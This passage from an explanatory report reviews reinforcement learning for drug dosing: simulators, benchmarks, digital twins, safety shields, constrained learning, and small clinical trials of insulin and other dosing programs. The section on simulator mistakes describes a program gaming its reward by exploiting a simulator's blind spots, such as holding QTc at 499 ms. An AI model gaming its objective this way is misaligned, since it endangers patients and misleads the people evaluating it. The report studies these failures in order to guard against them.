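The reinforcement-learning program was trained on the pharmacological model but did worse than that model used directly. When researchers already have a reasonable model of a drug, fitting it to each patient may work better than training a policy on it. However, the experiment tested only one version of each method. The team expects reinforcement learning to do best when a patient's response varies randomly from day to day and staff can measure it often, as in intensive care.

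### Intravenous sotalol: from simulation to patients

Simulation has already changed how doctors start sotalol, an antiarrhythmic. Oral sotalol takes about three days to reach its highest level, which is when the QTc is longest. In *Model-Informed Development of Sotalol Loading and Dose Escalation Employing an Intravenous Infusion*, Somberg, Vinks and colleagues (2020) looked for a way to reach that level within hours, so that doctors could see its effect on the first day.

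They fitted a model to blood levels and QTc readings from 15 healthy volunteers aged 18 to 45, each of whom had taken one oral and one intravenous dose. They then used it to simulate different dosing schedules. For a patient who will take 80 mg twice a day, they chose 60 mg into a vein over one hour, 80 mg by mouth five hours after the infusion starts, and another 80 mg by mouth 12 hours later. The drug's blood level peaks three times in about 21 hours, each time near the highest value it would reach in long-term treatment. They also used the model to work out schedules for people with failing kidneys, although it was fitted to data from healthy volunteers.

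The FDA approved one-day loading in March 2020. *Implementation of an intravenous sotalol initiation protocol* (2023) reports the results at one US health system that adopted it. Of 29 patients, 22 (76%) completed the loading. A slow heartbeat interrupted the infusion in seven patients and a long QT interval in three. All 20 patients in a comparison group who took sotalol by mouth completed their loading, though seven needed a lower dose. Patients who completed the intravenous schedule stayed in hospital for an average of 1.0 day, compared with 3.6 days for the oral group.

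The simulation correctly predicted that loading could fit into a day, at least for most patients, but it predicted the slow heartbeats less well. The real patients were 66 on average and had stubborn arrhythmias, so their hearts probably tolerated a beta-blocker less well than those of young volunteers. The summary of the health system's report gives no blood levels, so the error could be in the predicted levels or, more likely, in the predicted response to them.

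Somberg and colleagues acknowledged that their curves show the average response, that some people respond far more strongly, and that torsades can occur without an extreme QTc. The maker of intravenous sotalol paid for their study, and two of the researchers held a patent assigned to the company. None of the 29 patients had a sustained ventricular arrhythmia, but by the 3/*n* rule, a group of that size can't rule out a 10% risk.

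### The UVA/Padova diabetes simulator

The most widely used simulated patients have type 1 diabetes. Researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padua developed the UVA/Padova simulator to test programs that control insulin pumps. In the version of its equations that Luo sets out, glucose from a meal passes through the stomach and gut into the blood, and the liver releases more. Insulin makes tissues take up glucose and, after a delay, slows its release from the liver. The kidneys also remove some glucose when its level in the blood is high enough. The simulator's full collection has 100 virtual adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children, each with different values in the equations.

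Since 2008 the FDA has let developers of insulin-control programs submit simulator results instead of animal results when seeking permission for a human trial. The human trial is still required, and the FDA's acceptance doesn't extend to other drugs or to every use of the simulator. Frost and colleagues, for example, used the same virtual patients in their experiment on time bins, a purpose that needed no regulator's approval.

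Diabetes is also an unusually favourable case. Sensors measure glucose every few minutes, so researchers can compare the simulator with real patients in great detail. The main short-term danger, low glucose, is an extreme value of the same measurement. Researchers could check a dofetilide simulator's QTc predictions against ECGs, but that would leave the risk of torsades almost untested.

### Two collections of test environments

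Games researchers compare algorithms on a standard set of games. Two teams have tried to provide something similar for medicine.

*DTR-Bench* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) brought together four simulators: chemotherapy, chemotherapy combined with radiotherapy, sepsis, and insulin for diabetes. Many earlier simulators gave every patient the same parameters, so a program might score well by memorising one patient's responses. The team therefore added, in turn, variation between patients, noisy measurements and missing values. The table shows the best average score that any algorithm achieved, taken from the fuller results in Luo's thesis. Scores in different rows use different scales.

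| Treatment | Same parameters for all | Varied patients | Noise added | Missing values added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy | 371 | 170 | 134 | 132 |
| Chemotherapy and radiotherapy | 161 | 136 | 140 | 125 |
| Sepsis | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.09 | −0.05 |
| Insulin | 171 | −145 | −152 | −151 |

For insulin, every algorithm had a negative average score once the simulated patients varied. The best algorithm still beat all three crude policies (random doses, no drug and the maximum dose), the strongest of which scored −183. No algorithm was best in every setting, and giving the algorithms a memory of earlier measurements did not reliably help. In the simplest sepsis setting, one algorithm scored 0.17 without a memory and −0.17 with one. A hospital therefore can't assume that an algorithm that did well on one disease will do well on another.

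*EpiCare*, by Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick, is more abstract and generates imaginary diseases at random. Each disease has several hidden states, and the program receives only symptoms, which overlap between states. It chooses among 16 treatments until the patient recovers or time runs out. A treatment that works in one state may fail in another. An extreme symptom counts as an adverse event. For comparison, the team wrote a "standard care" policy that uses each treatment's average effectiveness but can't identify the hidden state.

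The researchers simulated a trial of 131,072 patients for each of eight diseases, trained several offline algorithms on the results and tested them on new simulated patients. Conservative Q-learning scored highest, and three other algorithms also beat standard care. Three of those four rely mainly on Q-values, and these also caused fewer adverse events, although they weren't specifically trained to avoid them.

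The advantage disappeared with fewer patients. The first algorithm to beat standard care needed 2,048 patients, while the largest real trial of this kind had 2,876. Below 256 patients, the same algorithm did worse than choosing treatments at random. The results also depended on the source of the records. In one disease, ordinary deep Q-learning scored 77 after learning from the randomised trial but −60 after learning from standard care, because patients under standard care seldom received the alternative treatments. Conservative Q-learning's score fell less, from 79 to 54.

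Hargrave and colleagues could also compare off-policy estimates with the true scores. Estimates of conservative Q-learning's score were off by about 11 points on average with weighted importance sampling, and by 106 with a regression model. The estimates were reasonably accurate only for two algorithms that mostly imitated the trial's treatment choices, and neither improved treatment. The researchers expect real medicine to be harder than EpiCare, their benchmark, so these results are probably optimistic. They also advise against adjusting EpiCare to resemble a particular disease.

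### How a program exploits a simulator's mistakes

A simulator can be accurate for ordinary doses and still mislead a program, because the program searches for the treatment that scores best. If the simulator underestimates the danger of an unusual treatment, that treatment scores too well and the program will tend to find it.

If the designers of a dofetilide simulator have no recorded torsades below a QT interval of 500 ms and set the risk there to zero, a program rewarded for higher doses will learn to keep patients at 499 ms. Doctors rarely do this on purpose, so the simulator may have predicted the outcomes of their treatment quite well. But the program would move many more patients into the range where the assumption does the most harm.

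Choosing the best of many policies has a similar effect. Suppose that 20 policies would each succeed in 70% of real patients, and that the simulator's estimate for each is about 3 percentage points too high or too low. The highest of the 20 estimates will be about 76% on average. Running a million more simulated patients won't correct this, because the error comes from the simulator's equations rather than chance.

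Designers can reduce the problem by *domain randomization*, which means varying the simulator's parameters during training so that a policy can't rely on one set of values. Pallarès López tried this on simulated patients in cardiogenic shock, using ranges estimated from real patients' pressure recordings. The policy trained on varied parameters performed better than one trained on fixed parameters when tested on a simulated patient with a weaker heart and more resistance in the veins than the starting patient used in training.

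In the dofetilide sketch, designers could vary the half-life from 8 to 25 hours and the QTc slope from 10 to 25 ms. Some simulated patients would then accumulate the drug slowly, and the program might learn to wait for a third ECG before relying on a reassuring first one. Varying the torsades curve as well would make the program less dependent on a single guess about the risk.

But randomization can vary only what the simulator contains. If the equations leave out potassium, no choice of ranges will produce a patient whose potassium falls overnight. The sicker patient in the cardiogenic shock study was simulated with the same equations as the others. Very wide ranges can also make a policy too cautious for most patients.

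Rare patients may have little influence on what the program learns, even when the simulator includes them. Suppose that one patient in 100 clears dofetilide slowly and has a 3% risk of torsades on the high dose. With a penalty of 20 for torsades, that risk lowers the average reward by 0.006. The program would still learn to use the high dose if it raised the reward for each of the other 99 patients by just 0.01. To prevent this, the designers would have to give the rare patients extra weight or set a separate limit on their risk.

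Another precaution is to test the policy in a different simulator from the one used for training. Augustin and colleagues found the dangerous behaviour at high INRs this way. However, this test will not reveal a mistaken assumption that both simulators share.

### Digital twins of real patients

A *digital twin* is a simulated patient designed to match one particular person and updated as new measurements arrive. In principle, a doctor could try several doses on the twin before giving one to the patient.

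Li, Li and Li (2026), in *Digital Twins and Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mechanical Circulatory Support Decisions*, reviewed the evidence for patients whose hearts need help from a pump. They argue that many models called digital twins don't qualify as such. A real twin needs an estimate of the patient's hidden condition, a link from that condition to the measurements, and a rule for how treatment changes it. It must also adjust to the individual and give accurate margins of error. The pharmacological model in the warfarin experiment comes close to meeting that standard.

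The review finds that cardiac twins work best when doctors are planning a single intervention and the heart changes little in the meantime. Researchers have used virtual hearts built from scans to find the tissue causing a dangerous arrhythmia, so that doctors can destroy it, and to predict how a heart will remodel after a patient receives a special pacemaker. Pump support is harder because the patient's condition changes from hour to hour and staff adjust several drugs at once.

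Li and colleagues found only three studies that built twins, simulators or learned policies for these pumps. One, from 2024, used data from 211 patients and only predicted blood pressure. Another, from 2026, used records of 379 patients to train a policy for gradually withdrawing support. That team tested its twin's predictions on patients kept out of training, which is a proper test of forecasting, but then estimated the policy's value inside the same twin. If the twin wrongly predicted that patients would tolerate a quick withdrawal, the policy would learn to withdraw support quickly and would still score well in the twin.

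None of the three studies had used a program prospectively, even silently, with its advice hidden from staff. The rewards measured pressures and flows, not survival. The review concludes that twins can improve short-term forecasts, but that studies using them have not yet shown that a learned policy helps patients. It also cites FDA guidance under which developers must define a model's "context of use", the specific question it will answer, and show that it is credible for that question. Evidence that a twin forecasts pressure well is therefore not enough to justify using it to set the pump.

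One person chose the review's studies without a fixed protocol, and the authors admit that they may have favoured work that supports their argument. But the objection to testing a policy in the simulator it was trained in doesn't depend on which studies were chosen, because it follows from how such a test works.

A dofetilide twin would have some advantages over a twin for pump support. Loading involves about six decisions, and an ECG follows each dose. The twin could re-estimate the patient's half-life and QTc slope after every reading and forecast the next one. Researchers could check those forecasts within hours, in real patients, without changing anyone's treatment. A forecast that the QTc will pass 500 ms after the third dose might help a doctor decide on the second. Forecasts of torsades would be much harder to check because cases are rare.

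## Limiting what the program may do

Designers can learn little about torsades from old records and simulated patients because it is rare. They can still prevent some of a program's mistakes by limiting what it may do. The strictest limit is a *shield*, a fixed rule that removes or replaces unsafe actions regardless of what the program has learned. For example, a shield could block a fourth dose of dofetilide at a QTc of 510 ms even if that dose had the highest Q-value.

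### Before or after the choice

Komp and colleagues describe two kinds of shield. A pre-emptive shield gives the program a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the program choose first, then checks the choice and replaces it if it is unsafe. Both stay in place after training, because the program may encounter a situation that did not come up in training.

A post-posed shield is easier to add to an existing program, but the review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* warns that it can confuse the learning. Suppose the program chooses 500 micrograms, the shield replaces this with 250, and the patient does well. If the program credits the result to 500, it will learn to value a dose the patient never received. The review's remedy is to credit the action actually taken, here 250 micrograms.

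Either kind requires someone to know in advance, at least roughly, which actions are unsafe and when. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) calls this requirement the main downside of shielding. In its experiments, shielded programs did at least as well as unshielded ones, and most learned better.

### A pacemaker with a shield

In *Correct-by-Construction Reinforcement Learning of Cardiac Pacemakers from Duration Calculus Requirements* (2023), Dole, Gupta and colleagues tested a shield on a simulated heart in which every third beat failed to pass from the atria to the ventricles. A standard pacemaker supplies the missing beat after a fixed delay, which patients can feel as an uneven rhythm. The team wanted a program that would time the beat to match the heart's own rhythm.

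As Komp and colleagues describe it, the shield had two rules about the delay between an atrial beat and the paced ventricular beat:

1. The delay may not be shorter than the heart's own most recent delay.
2. The delay may not be longer than the maximum set for the device.

If the heart's last natural delay was 160 ms and the maximum was 250 ms, the program could pace at any point between the two. The lower limit gives the heart time to beat on its own before the device paces it, and the upper limit prevents a long pause.

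The simulated heart sped up and slowed down at random. The standard pacemaker always supplied the missing beat at time step 15, however fast the heart was beating. The program learned to supply it two steps after the natural beat was due, the margin set by the reward. In one part of the test, a natural beat was due at step 891, and the program paced at step 893.

Dole and colleagues generated their shield from a full set of pacemaker requirements, including a maximum heart rate. During the test, the program often tried to pace immediately after an atrial beat, which the requirements forbid, and the shield blocked it each time. So the program had learned good timing but not how to avoid this error, and it would have been unsafe without the shield. The test used one simple simulated heart and no patients.

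### The dofetilide label as a shield

Dofetilide's label already consists largely of rules that a computer could check. A shield based on Pfizer's text would need the following information:

- **Before the first dose:** the QTc, heart rate and any abnormal conduction in the ventricles; age, sex, weight and serum creatinine; potassium; any history of long QT syndrome; and every other drug the patient takes.
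- **After each dose:** the QTc and heart rate, with the times of the dose and the reading.
- **Throughout:** any new drug and any change in potassium or kidney function.

The dofetilide label bars verapamil, ketoconazole, trimethoprim, the heartburn remedy cimetidine and the diuretic hydrochlorothiazide, among others. Hydrochlorothiazide raised total exposure to dofetilide by only 27%, but it nearly tripled dofetilide's effect on the QTc over time, partly because it lowers potassium. A shield that checked only for drugs that greatly raise dofetilide levels would miss hydrochlorothiazide.

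The program's possible actions are the label's four dose levels (500, 250 and 125 micrograms twice daily, and 125 micrograms once daily) and stopping the drug. The table uses the limits for patients with normal conduction.

| Next dose | Situation | Actions the shield removes |
|---|---|---|
| First | Baseline QTc above 440 ms, creatinine clearance under 20, a barred drug, or potassium outside the normal range | All doses |
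| First | None of these | Doses above the starting dose for the patient's kidneys |
| Second | QTc up by more than 15%, or above 500 ms | The current dose and anything higher |
| Second | QTc within both limits | Any increase |
| Third to sixth | QTc above 500 ms at any check since the second dose | All doses |
| Third to sixth | QTc at or below 500 ms | Any increase |
| Any after the first | No valid ECG since the last dose | All doses, until there is one |

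The last row is an addition, because Pfizer's dosing steps don't cover a missing ECG. Doses are usually 12 hours apart and the ECG is due two or three hours after each one, so staff have about nine hours to repeat a failed recording. If there is still no reading when the next dose is due, the shield withholds the dose and calls a doctor. It must not treat the missing QTc as normal or reuse the previous value. When dosing resumes, the shield must also block a double dose, which the label forbids after a missed one.

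The shield should reject ECGs recorded outside the window of two to three hours after a dose, because a late reading can miss the need for a dose reduction. Suppose a patient's QTc rises from 430 to 502 ms two and a half hours after the first dose, which calls for a reduction. If the staff don't record the ECG until eight hours after the dose, the blood level will have fallen by about a third and the QTc will be about 479 ms, which is within both limits.

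A shield that followed the label literally would also have a gap. Under the label, a QTc above 500 ms after the first dose means lowering the dose, and the rule to stop the drug applies only from the second dose onwards. So if the QTc reached 560 ms after the first dose, the shield would still allow another, smaller dose. Most doctors would presumably stop the drug at that point, so a designer should ask them what limit to add. Komp and colleagues warn that turning clinical rules into exact instructions is difficult and error-prone.

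### One patient, with and without the shield

The simulated patient who clears dofetilide slowly has a baseline QTc of 420 ms and kidney function good enough for a 500-microgram dose. A program trained only to avoid stopping the drug, as in the dofetilide study, might continue that dose throughout. The table compares this with two paths that the shield allows.

| QTc after dose | No shield, 500 throughout | Shield, 500 while allowed | Shield, 250 from the third dose |
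|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 460 | 460 | 460 |
| 2 | 486 | 486 | 486 |
| 3 | 504 | 504 | 484 |
| 4 | 515 | Drug stopped | 482 |
| 5 | 523 | – | 481 |
| Risk of torsades | 0.5% to 3% | 0.2% to 0.6% | 0.2% to 0.4% |

The risks come from the two invented curves in the earlier sketch, in which the danger doubles with every 20 ms or every 10 ms. On either curve, the shield removes most of the risk by stopping the drug after the third dose, but the patient goes home without the drug. The third path lowers the dose instead, which keeps the patient on the drug at a similar risk. The shield permits this reduction but doesn't require it, so the program would have to learn when to make it.

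The third path also departs from the label, since Pfizer recommends no further reductions for QTc after the first check. Making that recommendation a hard rule would exclude the best of the three paths. Doctors may choose lower doses than the procedure gives, so the shield in this example treats the recommendation as advice.

The label's rules respond to the latest QTc and don't predict the next one. The review of shields describes a stricter kind that allows an action only if the program can still avoid every forbidden state afterwards, whatever happens. Such a shield might block the third dose of 500 because that dose would push the QTc past 500 ms. But the shield would need a model of how this patient clears the drug, and after two ECGs the model might still be wrong.

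### Limiting the average harm

Designers can also limit how often a harm occurs. A *constrained Markov decision process* has a second score, the cost C, alongside the reward. The program must

maximise E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …] subject to E[C₁ + C₂ + C₃ + …] ≤ d

where E stands for the average over patients and d is the limit. If C is 1 when a patient has torsades and 0 otherwise, the second sum is the torsades rate.

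The usual way to solve this is the multiplier method, which turns the limit back into a penalty and adjusts the penalty automatically. The program maximises the reward minus P times the cost. After each round of training, it updates P:

P_new = P_old + η × (torsades rate − d)

The penalty P increases when the rate of torsades is above the limit and decreases when the rate is below it, but P never goes below zero. The constant η sets the size of the adjustment.

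In an earlier example, a high dose succeeded in 75% of patients and caused torsades in 1%, while a low dose succeeded in 65% and caused it in 0.2%. The preferred dose changed at P = 12.5. Suppose the limit is 0.5%, η is 1,000 and P starts at 5:

- At P = 5 the program prefers the high dose. The rate is 0.5 percentage points over the limit, so P rises to 10.
- At 10 it still prefers the high dose, and P rises to 15.
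- At 15 it prefers the low dose. The rate is now 0.3 points under the limit, so P falls to 12, and the program switches back.

P keeps moving around 12.5. Over many rounds the program uses the high dose 37.5% of the time, which gives a torsades rate of exactly 0.5% and a success rate of 68.75%. The designers now have to choose d instead of P. They also need a simulator or a very large set of records, because 300 real patients would have only one or two cases of torsades at that rate. The program breaks the limit in its first two rounds, so meeting the limit by the end of training doesn't protect patients treated during training.

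A limit on the average risk can also hide a high risk for some patients. If nine patients in ten have a 0.2% risk and the tenth has a 3.2% risk, the average is still 0.5%. The limit allows this arrangement, so the program may choose it if it brings the most successes. Even when all patients are alike, the solution above gives 37.5% of them, perhaps chosen at random, a dose with five times the risk of the other dose.

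A shield's rule applies to each patient separately. From the third dose onwards, nobody with a QTc above 500 ms gets another dose, however many successes that would add in other patients. But torsades can occur below 500 ms, so the rule doesn't guarantee any particular torsades rate. The two methods can work together, with the shield removing doses that no patient should have and the constraint limiting the harm from the rest.

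*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also describes shields based on probability, which allow an action if the program can still keep the risk of harm below a threshold afterwards. Such a shield does not count risks already taken. If the threshold is 0.5% and each dose carries a 0.4% risk, the shield will allow every dose, because the risk from that dose onward would be only 0.4% if the program then stopped. Over six doses, the risk adds up to 2.4%.

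### Staying near known data on a heart pump

When nobody can list all the unsafe actions, designers can discourage the program from choosing unfamiliar ones. *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (Tumay, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts pump too little blood. These patients are supported by a small pump inside the heart, and doctors wean them off it by lowering its speed in steps. The manufacturer suggests steps of two levels with a check after each, but practice varies widely between teams.

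The team had records of 379 patients, averaging 65.5 hours each. Each hour, the program chose one of eight pump levels. Its reward depended on blood pressure, heart rate and pulse strength. It also included a penalty for abrupt changes and a bonus for lowering the pump level while the patient was stable.

The "guardian" is a second model that estimates how common each combination of patient state and pump level is in the records. It calculates

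u = τ − log p(state, action)

where p is the estimated density of similar cases and τ is a threshold. The program then trains on the reward minus λ × u. If a combination is 100 times rarer than the threshold, u is 4.6 and the program loses 4.6λ. If it is ten times more common, u is −2.3 and the program gains a small bonus. Batch-constrained Q-learning removes rare actions altogether, but here a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty.

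Earlier methods penalised actions whose results were hard to predict. Tumay and colleagues object that results can be hard to predict even where there are plenty of records, because patients vary. When they added random noise to most of the records in a test on artificial data, the reward of a method that penalises unpredictable results fell by 10.6%, while the guardian method's hardly changed.

They then trained the policies on the real records and tested each one in 1,000 simulated six-hour periods, repeated five times. The table includes support value regularisation, the method with the second-highest reward.

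| | Doctors' decisions | Imitation of doctors | Runner-up | Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the patient's condition | 0.557 | 0.175 | 0.530 | 0.687 |
| Abrupt pump changes (lower is better) | 1.79 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Weaning score (higher is better) | 0.053 | 0.345 | 0.166 | 0.173 |

The near-zero score for abrupt changes looks odd for a policy meant to turn the pump down. The main definition counts only changes of more than two levels, so a policy that weans gradually would score zero. (An appendix gives a formula that counts every change, but that is hard to reconcile with the weaning scores.)

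These results come from a digital twin that was trained on the same hospital records and also helped train the program. This is presumably the 379-patient study that Li and colleagues criticised for testing a policy in its own twin. Tumay and colleagues prove a lower limit on the policy's real performance, but the proof assumes that the twin's errors grow in step with the rarity of the data. The records contain few cases of unstable patients at low pump levels, so the assumption is hardest to check where weaning is most dangerous. The team wrote its own definitions of a stable patient and had not yet asked intensive-care doctors to review them. The pump's maker helped fund the work.

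### Learning the spread of outcomes

A Q-value is an average, so it can hide a small chance of serious harm. Suppose one insulin dose earns 0.10 points in every patient. Another earns 0.20 in 95 patients out of 100 and −1 in the other five, whose glucose falls dangerously low. The second has the higher average (0.14), but its worst 5% of outcomes average −1. *Distributional* reinforcement learning estimates the whole range of outcomes for each action, so a designer can also compare doses by their worst results.

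*A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* combined this approach with conservative Q-learning. The resulting program, GLUCOSE, recommends an insulin dose every hour for the first day after heart surgery. The team trained it on 5,228 patients and tested it on 920 others from the same hospital and 649 from a multi-hospital database. They used fitted Q-evaluation to estimate its total reward.

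| Test patients | GLUCOSE (95% interval) | Clinicians (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Same hospital | 0.00 (−0.07 to 0.06) | −1.29 (−1.37 to −1.20) |
| Other hospitals | −0.63 (−0.74 to −0.52) | −1.02 (−1.16 to −0.89) |

Some of the program's lead in the first row is probably luck, because the team trained 200 versions and kept the one with the best result on those same 920 patients. In the second row, the lead shrinks from 1.29 points to 0.39. The team also grouped the records into one-hour blocks. Frost and colleagues found that this can reverse the apparent order of cause and effect, and fitted Q-evaluation may miss the error.

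The reward may also have favoured the program. It gives the full 0.2 points for glucose of 140 to 180 mg/dL, the usual target in intensive care, and −1 below 70 or from 220 upwards. A reading of 100 scores about −0.49, the same as a reading of 203. Clinicians who were content with 100 would therefore lose points, even though 100 falls within the range of 70 to 180 that the study itself used as its measure of good control. GLUCOSE gave less insulin than the clinicians did at readings below 180, as this reward would encourage.

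The comparison with clinicians didn't depend on the reward. Two senior endocrinologists (hormone specialists) recommended hourly doses for 20 of the test patients, after seeing each patient's whole record, including what happened later. The team measured how far, on average, other recommendations were from the endocrinologists'.

| Source of the doses | Same hospital (units) | Other hospitals (units) |
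|---|---|---|
| GLUCOSE | 0.90 | 1.90 |
| Clinicians who treated the patients | 1.97 | 2.24 |
| Senior intensive-care doctors | 0.82 | 1.58 |
| Junior intensive-care doctors | 1.15 | 2.15 |
| Nurse practitioners | 1.23 | 2.28 |

GLUCOSE's doses were significantly closer to the endocrinologists' than the treating clinicians' doses were. Its differences from the other three groups could be due to chance. Those groups had also seen the whole record, while GLUCOSE had only the information available at each hour. Two more intensive-care doctors, who didn't know where each set of doses came from, rated GLUCOSE's at least as safe, effective and acceptable as the clinicians'.

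This is good evidence that the doses look sensible to experts, but it is still unknown whether they would keep more patients in range, because nobody received them. The study also does not show how much the distributional part contributed. Estimating the spread makes a program cautious only if the program gives extra weight to bad outcomes when choosing a dose, and the team reported its estimated returns as averages.

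GLUCOSE also has a hard limit of 10 units an hour. Only 2.3% of recorded doses in the training hospital's database were higher, and the team wanted a doctor to handle those cases. The limit prevents extreme doses, but five units could still be too much for a patient whose glucose is already 80.

### Harms outside the rules

A shield protects only against the dangers its designers include. The dofetilide shield can't block trimethoprim if nobody recorded it, and it has no rule for the dangerous pause when fibrillation stops. Even perfect enforcement of the label would probably leave the torsades rate near the 0.8% seen on the recommended regimen, unless the program inside the shield learned to lower it.

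Designers could tighten the rules, but a shield that allowed no risk of torsades would never allow dofetilide. The review of shields illustrates the trade-off with a simulated delivery drone in gusty wind. With a shield that allowed no risk of a crash, the drone took a long detour and earned less reward. It learned faster and earned more with shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk than with the strict shield or no shield.

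Strict rules also reduce what a program can learn. If the dofetilide shield enforced every recommendation in the label, including the exact dose, the program would have only one permitted action at each step and nothing to decide. The looser version lets the program lower the dose or stop early. That freedom is enough to study whether earlier reductions keep more patients on the drug, which Levy and colleagues couldn't answer from their records. The program still couldn't discover whether some patients do better on more than the label allows.

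### When doctors approve without checking

As a final safeguard, most designers have the program only recommend a dose and leave the decision to a doctor. The GLUCOSE team proposes this arrangement. A doctor can notice things that no rule covers, such as a patient who looks unwell or a drug missing from the record. But the safeguard works only if the doctor checks the recommendation.

A program that makes one recommendation per hour for each of ten intensive-care patients makes 240 a day. Suppose 2% of them are harmful, and a doctor who checks carefully catches 80% of those. If the doctor checks every recommendation, about one harmful dose a day gets through. If the doctor checks one in four and accepts the rest, about four do. The better the program is, the harder it is to keep checking, because almost every check finds nothing wrong.

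Plausible mistakes are the hardest to catch. A doctor would probably question 50 units of insulin, but might accept four units when two would have been right. If doctors routinely accept the program's doses, a high rate of agreement is also weak evidence that the program is good, because they may have stopped checking.

A hospital could ask doctors to enter their own dose before they see the program's, at least for a sample of patients. This would take time, but it would show how often the doctors and the program really agree. The shield should also stay active after a doctor approves a dose. If the QTc is 510 ms after the third dose of dofetilide, one click on "accept" shouldn't be enough to release the fourth.

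## Trials in people and the rules that govern them

Very few learned treatment programs have been tried on patients. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies of offline reinforcement learning published between 2016 and 2026. Only three had a prospective human trial, in which researchers used the program on people and then recorded what happened. Two others used simulated patients. The remaining 45, including the warfarin study by Petch and colleagues, used only old records.

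The three trials treated 36 people between them, and only one of the three involved a drug.

### Brain stimulation and pelvic exercises

In *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment*, Gao, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested a program on four patients with electrodes in their brains. The devices approved in the US at the time stimulated the brain at a constant strength, which drained the battery and could impair speech or walking. The program adjusted the strength from moment to moment according to the brain's electrical activity.

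In each cycle, the team collected data at a clinic visit, trained new versions of the program while the patient was away, used past data to estimate how well each version would do, and tested the most promising ones at the next visit. The program controlled symptoms about as well as constant stimulation and used significantly less energy. The estimates ranked the versions accurately, which researchers can rarely check in real patients. Some of the early training data could come from a controller that picked strengths at random within a set range. Staff can turn down a stimulator at once, which they can't do with a capsule the patient has already swallowed.

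In *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) treated 16 men who leaked urine after prostate surgery. For three months, an app adjusted their pelvic-floor exercises, fluid intake and toilet timing. Preset limits prevented abrupt changes, and a clinician reviewed recommendations when the program's confidence was low. The median number of leaks fell from seven a day to four. But the trial had no comparison group, and this kind of incontinence often improves within a year of surgery. It is also unclear how much the program explored, because the paper rules out real-time exploration in patients but also describes an epsilon-greedy rule.

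### Insulin in hospital

The drug trial tested RL-DITR, a program that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Wang, Liu and colleagues developed it from the records of 12,981 patients in Shanghai (*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, 2023). One network, the patient model, predicts how a patient's glucose will respond to each dose. A second network chooses doses and learns partly by testing them on the patient model. A penalty for departing from the doctors' recorded doses keeps its choices close to those doses.

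The patient model was not very precise. On test records, its glucose predictions were off by 2.1 mmol/L on average, almost the full width of the pre-meal target range (5.6 to 7.8). The team therefore had good reason to test the program in steps before relying on it:

| Step | Patients | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Old records from a hospital used in development | 40 | Doses differed from an expert panel's by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for intermediate and 0.95 for senior |
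| Old records from another hospital | 45 | Experts who didn't know the source preferred the program's plan to the treating doctor's in 64% of cases |
| Live use, with doctors judging each plan | 20 | Doctors adopted 77.5% of the plans at a second review |
| Feasibility trial | 16 | Average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L |

In the final trial, a doctor reviewed the doses twice a day for up to five days and could reject any of them. Doctors adopted 90.2% of the recommendations. Time in the target range rose from 61.4% in the first 24 hours to 85.5% in the last 24, while time below the range hardly changed (1.2% and 1.3%). No patient had severe low glucose, but with 16 patients the true rate could still be as high as about 17%.

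The trial had no comparison group, and these patients would probably have improved anyway, because they had been admitted to bring their glucose under control and were eating standard hospital meals. The team chose the number of patients by assuming a fall of 2.5 mmol/L, based on what doctors' own dose adjustments achieve, and the program produced exactly that fall. It may have dosed as well as a doctor, but the trial gives no evidence that it did better.

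A later randomised trial at some of the same hospitals provides stronger evidence, though for a different program. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 149 patients to insulin doses recommended by a program or chosen by senior diabetes specialists. Over five days, patients spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range with the program and 73.6% with the specialists, a difference of 2.7 percentage points (95% interval −2.7 to 8.0). The team had decided in advance to call the program "noninferior" if the interval excluded a loss of more than six points, and it did. Neither group had severe low glucose or ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Doctors followed 752 of the program's 760 recommendations, so the trial came close to testing its doses alone.

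This program does not appear to use reinforcement learning. Ying and colleagues trace it to *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), whose best model was XGBoost, a supervised method that combines many decision trees. In that study, 23 patients used the program for a week, and their average daily glucose fell from 11.3 to 7.9 mmol/L. Glucose fell less with RL-DITR, but the comparison is rough because the patients were different and the RL-DITR trial was shorter. Supervised learning may be enough when the doctors whose records it learns from already dose well.

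The same caution applies to a trial announced in the University of Virginia's *New CDT Algorithm Can Better Manage Type 2 Diabetes, Study Finds* (2026). Thirty people adjusted their insulin for 16 weeks, some on weekly advice from an algorithm and others by checking their own blood sugar. Time in range rose from 54.1% to 75.3% with the algorithm and from 50.2% to 55.3% without it. The announcement doesn't describe the algorithm as reinforcement learning. *Titration of Long-Acting Insulin Using Continuous Glucose Monitoring and Smart Insulin Pens* (El Fathi, Fabris and Breton, 2022) presents an earlier method from the same group, designed for type 1 diabetes, that fits equations to each patient's data and searches for the best dose. The new algorithm may work similarly. Its users also wore continuous glucose monitors, which may have helped them regardless of the advice.

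Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, searched for randomised trials up to July 2026 and found seven, including the one by Ying and colleagues. None found an increase in severe low glucose. Most were small and short, and one had only six participants. The review's definition of AI covers neural networks, adaptive algorithms and several other techniques, so its favourable conclusion can't be credited to reinforcement learning.

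### Warfarin and antiarrhythmics

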